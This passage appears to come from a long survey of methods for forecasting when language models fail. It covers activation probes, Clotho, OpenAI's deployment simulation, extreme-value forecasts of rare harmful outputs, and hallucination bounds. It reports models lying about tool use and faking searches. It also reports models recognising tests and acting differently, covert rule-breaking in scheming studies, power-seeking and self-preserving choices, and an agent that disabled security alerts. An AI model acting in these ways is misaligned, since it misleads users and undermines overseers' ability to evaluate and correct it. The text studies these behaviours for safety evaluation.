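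These predictors can raise their AUROC by telling easy problems from hard ones, just as an assessor can by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. In an invented example, a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A predictor that scores every program for the easy problem 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90. Among programs for the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5 because they all get the same score.

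Campos and colleagues found a milder version of this. After a change of language, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. They also tested a probe that used Qwen3-Coder's activations from just before it wrote any code. When the language stayed the same, this probe scored 0.89 over all programs, as high as a probe that used activations from when the model judged the finished program. Among programs for the same problem, it scored 0.51.

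Hard problems may remain recognizable on a new benchmark even if the mistakes in the programs look different. Recognizing them helps in deciding which problems need extra checks, but much less in choosing the best of ten programs. The law firm would have the same difficulty choosing among several drafts of one clause.

Sample agreement, which also identifies hard problems rather than faulty programs, gave results that varied by model and benchmark. Campos and colleagues used EigenScore, which measures how far the activations from several answers to one problem spread out. For Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore was no better than guessing on LiveCodeBench (0.50) but nearly as good as the other signals on BigCodeBench (0.66). For gpt-oss, the pattern reversed, with 0.66 on LiveCodeBench and 0.52 on BigCodeBench.

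In *Clotho*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar variation with *semantic entropy*, which groups ten answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the actual success rate was 0.73 on a task of adding only the odd numbers in a list, but 0.19 on finding errors in Python code. Measuring agreement between answers doesn't require a fitted predictor that a shift could break, but it may still not work on a new task.

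### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

Correlates can be worth measuring even if causes transfer better. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found an example. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could label all of them correctly by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets.

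The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string. On the new kind, some rejected nearly everything, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted nearly everything. A few judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have done this on the familiar strings, because they would have mislabelled half of the bad ones. As with the BERT copies that differed only on unusual sentences, the models' scores on familiar inputs didn't predict how they would behave elsewhere.

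Their attention patterns were more informative. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights on the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones from all other positions. In "())(", only the third bracket is at such a position. A head qualified if it made this distinction on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. The researchers didn't need the new strings to find these heads, yet models with a qualifying head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to those strings.

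They then tested whether these heads were responsible for the behaviour by forcing the models' attention to spread evenly over all earlier tokens. In models with heads that always attend to violations, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. Other heads attend to violations only if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. In models with these heads, the change made the nesting rule *stronger*. The attention pattern predicted that these models would follow the rule, even though it was weakening the rule.

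Similarly, a fire with ten engines outside has probably done more damage than a fire with one, even though the engines reduce the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to recognize nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

A repeat of the test used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. The training examples didn't show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Attention to the main-clause verb predicted that a model would use the main-clause rule on new sentences, but removing this attention left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

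Looking for the causes of a model's behaviour can help to find signals that transfer, at least in tasks with a known procedure, but each signal still has to be tested. Huang and colleagues go further and write that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues' results show that this is too strong. A feature that merely correlates with the behaviour can transfer if it arises from the same learning that produces the behaviour and the shift doesn't separate the two. The results on gpt-oss also weaken the argument, because a subspace there could control the answer without predicting errors.

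Even a component's causal role can change after a shift. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by an average of 0.6% but had large effects on new ones, and the effects in the two settings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers who test a component only on familiar data could therefore conclude that it hardly matters when it matters a great deal on new data.

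Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole model will follow, using hundreds of tiny models and a short list of possible rules, whereas counterfactual simulation estimates whether one answer is right. A firm with a single large model doesn't have hundreds of similar models to compare it with, and usually has no list of the rules the model might have learned.

### A probe that supplies a second answer

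Probes can also transfer without any search for causes. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied *binding errors*, in which a model attaches the wrong property to a person or thing, such as assigning the landlord's duty to the tenant. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns.

The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the right action from a model's activations. On questions the models got wrong, the probe still found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions. So in some cases the activations contained the right action even though the model gave a different one.

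This makes the probe's confidence a poor guide to errors, because the probe may be confident in the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore used a signed score. If the probe gives its answer a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the model gives the same answer and −0.8 when it gives a different one. Across 16 models, this score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the models' own confidence. Without the sign, the probe's confidence had an AUROC only 0.003 higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

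They then froze the probes and changed the test in three ways, using new words, new distracting prose or a different amount of distracting text. The probes' average lead over confidence across six models was 0.100, and the probes led for every model under each change. When they combined two changes, the probes still led for five of the six models. For the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, the probe scored 0.08 below confidence under one combination and 0.15 below under the other. This model also had the smallest lead before any shift, at 0.018.

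The published shift tests compare the frozen probes only with confidence, which may be too easy a baseline. On familiar prompts, the signed score wasn't clearly better than predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers and needs no probe. It's therefore unclear whether the frozen probes would also beat entropy after a shift.

The task is also artificial, with one-word answers. The method stopped working in a variant that resembles real contracts. When a later instruction replaced one of the listed actions, as an amendment might replace a duty, the probe did little better than guessing on the questions the model got wrong.

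### Clotho

The probes described so far need the model's answer, or at least labels for many right and wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues designed Clotho to find likely failures before the model writes anything, using as few labels as possible. It uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

Clotho starts from about ten inputs that the model handles correctly. It fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, to their activations. New inputs then get a score of

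surprise = −log p(h)

where p(h) is the density of the mixture at the activations h. An input far from all the clusters has a low density and a high surprise, so Clotho predicts that the model will fail on it.

Clotho improves the mixture by selecting more inputs for a person to label. Half could belong to several clusters, which helps locate the boundaries, and half are as far as possible from everything labelled so far. Clotho then refits the mixture to all the inputs that the model got right. Several clusters are useful because correct inputs can form separate groups. A simpler method that measures distance from a single centre classifies a small, distant group as failures even if the model handles it well.

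With 500 labels per task, or 5.4% of the inputs on average, Clotho reached an average AUROC of 0.716 across eight tasks and three open models, compared with 0.655 for the single-centre method. These results are for new inputs from the same task, and there are signs that the fitted clusters would not carry over to a different task. Yoon and colleagues measured how well right and wrong inputs separate on a spelling task. The separation was 0.74 when they analysed the activations along directions taken from the spelling inputs, and 0.31 when they used directions taken from a news classification task. The law firm would probably have to label new examples when it moved from termination dates to liability clauses.

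The ranking of inputs did carry over to other models. Yoon and colleagues used it to choose test inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose activations they couldn't see. The top 100 inputs led to 42.5 failures on average, compared with 18.7 for a random selection. A firm could therefore run an open model on its contracts and use the ranking to decide which of a commercial model's answers a lawyer should check first.

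How much this helps depends on the open model. On the odd-number task, the 500 inputs ranked highest using Llama's activations contained 242 GPT-4o mini failures, while those ranked highest using Gemma's contained 103, no more than a random selection. When the task was repairing broken data files, Mistral's ranking did worse than random selection, finding 8 GPT-4o mini failures instead of 15. All three commercial models are small versions from 2025 or earlier, and Yoon and colleagues note that models trained to reason may organize their activations differently.

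## Do tests before release forecast how often a deployed model misbehaves?

A vendor about to release a new model needs to know how often it will give wrong answers and how often it will misbehave in other ways, such as making false claims of having used a tool or helping someone plan a crime. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary use, and nobody can count how often it happens there until the model is released.

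Standard safety tests don't show how often a deployed model will misbehave, because developers choose difficult prompts for them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, comes from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, failed 21% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ordinary use, it produced harassment in 0.06% of its replies and disallowed sexual content in 0.11%. The test rate was more than 300 times the rate in ordinary use for harassment and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor works for both.

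### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that avoids hand-picked prompts. It's called *deployment simulation*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
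2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and let another model apply it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

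The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the sample would not cover a law firm that uploads contracts.

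For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast how often each of 20 categories of misbehaviour would occur. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced it with their main forecasts, which came from an improved simulation. They made these the day before they looked at the outcomes, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. For the earlier models, the researchers ran the method in retrospect.

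GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a certain kind of lie in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. The method forecasts how often the grader will flag misbehavior, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

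| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But its forecast was about 21 times too low for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The old rate would have been a more accurate forecast.

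OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The direction of a change was easier to forecast than its size. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the Challenging Prompts also gave a forecast. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored 0% and the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts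 in 16.

To forecast whether a behavior would become more or less common, the researchers compared its simulated rates in the old and new models. If the simulation underestimates harassment by the same factor for both models, the error cancels out.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

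### The test against "no change"

Assuming that the new model will behave like the old one is the obvious naive baseline, and Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat it. They scored each category with

loss = −[θ × log(p) + (1 − θ) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and θ is the rate observed after release. A lower loss means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. For calculator hacking, the loss per 100,000 replies works out to about 388 for the simulation and 332 for the old rate, so the old rate wins by roughly 57 once rounding is allowed for.

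The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66). Its first forecasts, made before the release, were no better (p = 0.64).

This result is largely due to three categories. The simulation gained 97 points on lying about tools, but lost 100 on invented facts and 57 on calculator hacking. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. A forecast that is off by a given factor loses more points when the behaviour is common, so the test provides little evidence about the rarest categories.

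The simulation did better against the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmed. With the original forecasts, made before the release, p was 0.13.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

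This is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't help much in deciding when to trust a forecast, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A developer can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer to the actual rate in four of them. This small sample from one release suggests that a forecast of a large change still deserves a good deal of suspicion.

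### Where the errors came from

A forecast from old conversations can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, after the release. The error then splits into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay / forecast)

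In the first factor, the model and the conversations are the same, so any gap must come from the simulated environment or from chance. In the second, only the conversations differ. The two factors can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the deployment environment. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so at least a factor of eight must have come from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

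The change in users' requests mattered little here, but these releases were a few months apart and the models were from one family. Williams and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence about a model with very different abilities. It would be encouraging if the result held in general, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know what people will ask next year.

For many categories, the rate also varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

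### Copying the tools

The environment is hardest to copy when the model works as an agent. A programming agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's researchers had another language model generate the tool results instead. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and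 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were close to its rates in deployment. They also made forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, but comparing those forecasts with that model's later behaviour would be a harder test.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable the simulation was by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for *metagaming*, or thinking about how someone will grade or supervise its work.

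| Source of the conversations | GPT-5.2 judged it a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Six groups of standard tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first column probably overstates the problem with standard tests. GPT-5.2 mostly identified tests from obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py", and a model can identify a test without changing its answers. On competition mathematics problems, it classified nearly every conversation as a test but engaged in metagaming in only 1.5% of them. Metagaming rates were highest, at 62% and 76%, in tests of scheming and of cheating for a better score, where a change in behaviour would distort a forecast most.

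Some direct evidence indicates that models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, edited models' written reasoning in tests of covert rule-breaking. The models took more covert actions when the edits removed the suspicion of a test and fewer when the edits added it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. In the same project, the researchers had trained the model o3 to avoid such actions, which cut them from 13% to 0.4% of cases. OpenAI acknowledges in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that better recognition of tests may have distorted results like this one.

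OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a later post, describes a study in which models that engaged in a lot of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate of misbehavior in tests is a lower limit on the rate after release. Models' beliefs about a test's purpose may explain part of the gap. The tests still ranked the models roughly correctly, so here too they predicted the models' order better than their rates of misbehavior.

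The problem may grow, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that metagaming increased during training in o3 and newer models. OpenAI now says that deployment simulation has this problem too, because a capable model can spot inconsistencies in invented tool results. The 5.1% figure comes from ordinary chats with GPT-5.2 and may not hold for a newer agent in a simulated office.

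### A version with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote.

Forecasts based on 100,000 of these public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The public-data forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a modest result, though the public conversations were two to three years old.

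Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where such forecasts fail. They added two older models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for the six categories most related to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations involving such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting.

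Outsiders also usually can't read a commercial model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the dishonesty categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was larger for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model was unsure about.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat users. For the 11 models they could compare, this ranking was almost the same as the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). Everyday conversations may reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they couldn't check either ranking against real use without the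 other companies' private data.

All of these results come from OpenAI testing its own method on its own models, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* covers the study but relies on OpenAI's figures and leaves out the failed comparison with the old rates. OpenAI published that failure, along with corrections that weakened its own case, which is a reason to take the other numbers seriously. An outside check would require access to the private conversations, or another company willing to try the method and publish the results, including wrong forecasts.

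### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A popular model answers far more than 200,000 messages a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast behaviour that doesn't occur during testing.

A model's replies to the same query vary. It may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply the next time. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A test can therefore record a probability for each query, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of only a pass. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times or, for one exact reply, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

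Most of the danger often lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To forecast how extreme, Jones and colleagues use *extreme-value theory*. The average of many random draws tends towards a bell curve under broad conditions, whatever the draws look like individually. Something similar holds for the largest of many draws, which tends towards one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel curve, applies to the score

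ψ = −log(−log(p))

where p is the elicitation probability. In the upper tail of a Gumbel curve, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b, with a negative

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, and solving for Q(n) gives a power law:

−log(Q(n)) = C × n^(−k)

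where k = −1/a and C is another constant. In practice, the researchers fit the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a vendor tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and the single most dangerous one reaches 1 in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log(Q) has fallen from 8 to 4. The power law implies that it halves again with every further tenfold increase:

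| Number of queries | −log₁₀(Q) | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 32% |

If the vendor had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen nothing. To get the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in a deployment, one combines all the elicitation probabilities:

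chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries, each asked once, this comes to roughly one in three.

The extrapolation depends heavily on a few queries. If the most dangerous query in the test had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing misbehavior instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to about 1%.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

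Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. They usually tested for one exact sentence containing harmful information, because calculating its probability takes little compute.

The new method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than using only the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is, and the new method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

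The probability of one exact sentence is tiny and can vary over many orders of magnitude, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key piece of the harmful information. This is closer to what a developer cares about, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such a reply more than half the time.

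The researchers also tested whether an unusual system prompt would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test has pushed that probability above one half. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

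The evidence is limited to models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 series, released in 2024. The "deployments" in the experiments were further samples from the same source as the test, and the largest were about a thousand times its size. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody can check a billion queries in advance.

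The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, because the power law describes how the extremes grow as one draws more queries from a single distribution. But real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses once a model can do more. If the dangerous requests come from a different distribution, the ten highest scores in the test come from the tail of the wrong one.

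Williams and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs. They would sample more heavily from the conversations most likely to provoke it, then correct for the oversampling. If these conversations appear in the sample 100 times as often as in real use, each failure among them counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method uses the same reweighting formula, and it needs some old conversations that provoke the failure.

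### New tools and new uses

Conversations with an older model contain no examples of failures that depend on something it couldn't do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, and that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from these failures and began to monitor whole sessions. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take an unwanted action, very few of which would have arisen in a test that replayed one reply at a time.

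In another case that OpenAI has disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover automatic notifications too, and switched off security alerts. A chatbot that can only write text may misread the same instruction just as often, but replaying its conversations would never show it disabling an alert. The law firm would have a similar problem if it had only used a model to read contracts and now let it email clients. The firm couldn't learn how often the model will email the wrong person by replaying every past conversation and extrapolating from the riskiest.

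## Why do lists of error patterns rarely say which factor will dominate?

If the law firm has no old conversations to replay, it could consult a published list of what makes language models fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful. It proves a lower limit on a model's error rate and applies it to several causes, but doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes to a real model's errors.

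### An error bound and a list of causes

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and colleagues ask why a model would produce one even if its training text contained no mistakes. They begin with what looks like an easier task, sorting ready-made answers into valid and invalid ones. Half of the answers to be sorted are valid ones from the training text, and half are wrong ones picked at random. Any language model can do this if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Its mistakes at sorting then set a minimum for its mistakes at answering:

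error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and the frequency of those answers in the training text. δ tends to be small after next-word training, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

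Suppose a model always gives the right birthday for 80% of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for everyone else. Each of those dates gets 1/365, slightly below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies even the right date as an error. It misclassifies 20% of the valid answers, which is 10% of all the answers it classifies. Here V is 1 and δ is 0, so the minimum error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, since it occasionally guesses right.

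For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove a version that depends on the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a *base model*, which has had only next-word training, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction terms, one of which is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million.

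The bound also applies to models that are a poor fit for a task. A *trigram* model, for example, predicts each word from only the two before it, so it can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence. If both cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

The paper also lists questions too hard for any computer (breaking a strong code, for example), prompts that differ from the training text, and falsehoods in the training text. It notes that several causes can combine, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The general bound can't provide those estimates, because the formula doesn't depend on why the model sorts badly. A minimum error rate of 20% could come from rare facts, a poorly suited model, or some of each.

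Kalai and colleagues do compare two causes in one case. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times in May 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though there is only one. The question may have been too unlike its training text, or the model may have been badly suited to the task because it reads the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably, so Kalai and colleagues think the poor fit may be the greater factor, assuming both models had similar training data. But they needed a second model that didn't make the mistake to reach this conclusion, and the firm would usually want the answer before such a comparison exists.

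*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a broader survey, has the same gap. It classifies failures by the kind of reasoning involved and by whether the failure is fundamental, specific to an application, or a lack of robustness to small changes. For human-like biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, it lists three root causes: biased human writing in the training data, an architecture in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and human raters who reward biased answers. Replacing the raters might remove a bias they caused, but wouldn't remove one caused by the architecture. Song and colleagues consider the search for root causes incomplete for several kinds of failure, including failures to combine pieces of reasoning.

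Suppose a model reports a contract's original termination date instead of the amended one. At least three patterns in the survey could explain the error: earlier information can interfere with later updates, early information can act as an anchor, and irrelevant text can distract the model. The firm could put the amendment first or remove irrelevant clauses, but the list gives no reason to expect one change to help more than the other.

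### The same effect can look large or small

Researchers usually report a factor's effect as a difference in accuracy, and this difference depends on how hard the items were to begin with. The *log-odds* scale makes the dependence easier to see. If p is the probability of success, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. Suppose that unusual wording lowers a model's log-odds by 1.5 on every contract, whatever its difficulty:

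| Contracts (log-odds with usual wording) | Usual wording | Unusual wording | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (6) | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 |
| Easy (4) | 98.2% | 92.4% | 5.8 |
| Hard (1) | 73% | 38% | 35 |
| Nearly impossible (−3) | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.6 |

A tester who used only very easy contracts would conclude that wording hardly matters, while one who used hard contracts might call sensitivity to wording the model's main weakness. Task frequency may be a similar case, since its effect on o1-preview appeared only on the harder sorting and cipher items.

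Differences in task difficulty can also reverse the apparent order of two factors. Suppose length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 and wording lowers them by 1.5. One researcher measures the effect of length on hard contracts, where success falls from 73% to 62%, a drop of 11 points. Another measures the effect of wording on very easy contracts and finds a drop of 0.9 points. A reader who compares the two reports will think length matters much more, although wording has three times the effect on the log-odds.

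Even the choice between counting successes and counting errors can change where an effect looks larger. On the very easy contracts, unusual wording more than quadruples the error rate, from 0.25% to 1.1%. On the hard ones, it slightly more than doubles it, from 27% to 62%. The effect is larger on hard contracts in percentage points, but larger on easy ones as a ratio of error rates.

Reporting effects in log-odds would help, but penalties may not be constant on that scale either. The success rates for probable and improbable cipher answers imply a log-odds penalty of about 1.9 for GPT-4 and 2.6 for o1-preview. The newer model was much more accurate on both kinds of answer, but answer probability had a larger effect on it by this measure.

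### Factors that occur together

Suppose that all of the law firm's short contracts are clean digital files and all of its long ones are scans. The model makes errors on 10% of the short contracts and 40% of the long ones. Either length or scan quality could be responsible, and the two explanations fit the firm's records equally well. They give opposite forecasts for new clients:

| New client sends | If length causes the errors | If scanning causes them |
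|---|---|---|
| Long, clean files | 40% | 10% |
| Short scans | 10% | 40% |

The firm may not notice the problem for years. As long as its mix of contracts stays the same, forecasts based on length and forecasts based on scan quality will be equally accurate, and collecting more contracts of the same two kinds won't help it tell the two factors apart.

A few exceptions to the pattern would help, but only to a limited extent. In an ordinary linear regression with two factors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1 / (1 − r²) times what it would be if the factors were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the multiplier is about 10, so the firm would need roughly ten times as many contracts to estimate the effect of length with the same precision.

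Published error patterns often involve factors that vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A cipher that shifts letters by one place is both the simplest and one of the most common, so a model's success with it could be due to either. In school mathematics problems, part of the apparent effect of new numbers arose because the new numbers were also larger. Two patterns reported in separate papers may therefore describe the same errors.

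### Factors nobody recorded

The firm's trouble is worse if nobody has recorded scan quality. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) work out how far off a forecast can be because of an unrecorded factor. They consider both information outside the text, such as who wrote it, and information that a person could read in the text but that is lost when a model turns the text into numbers.

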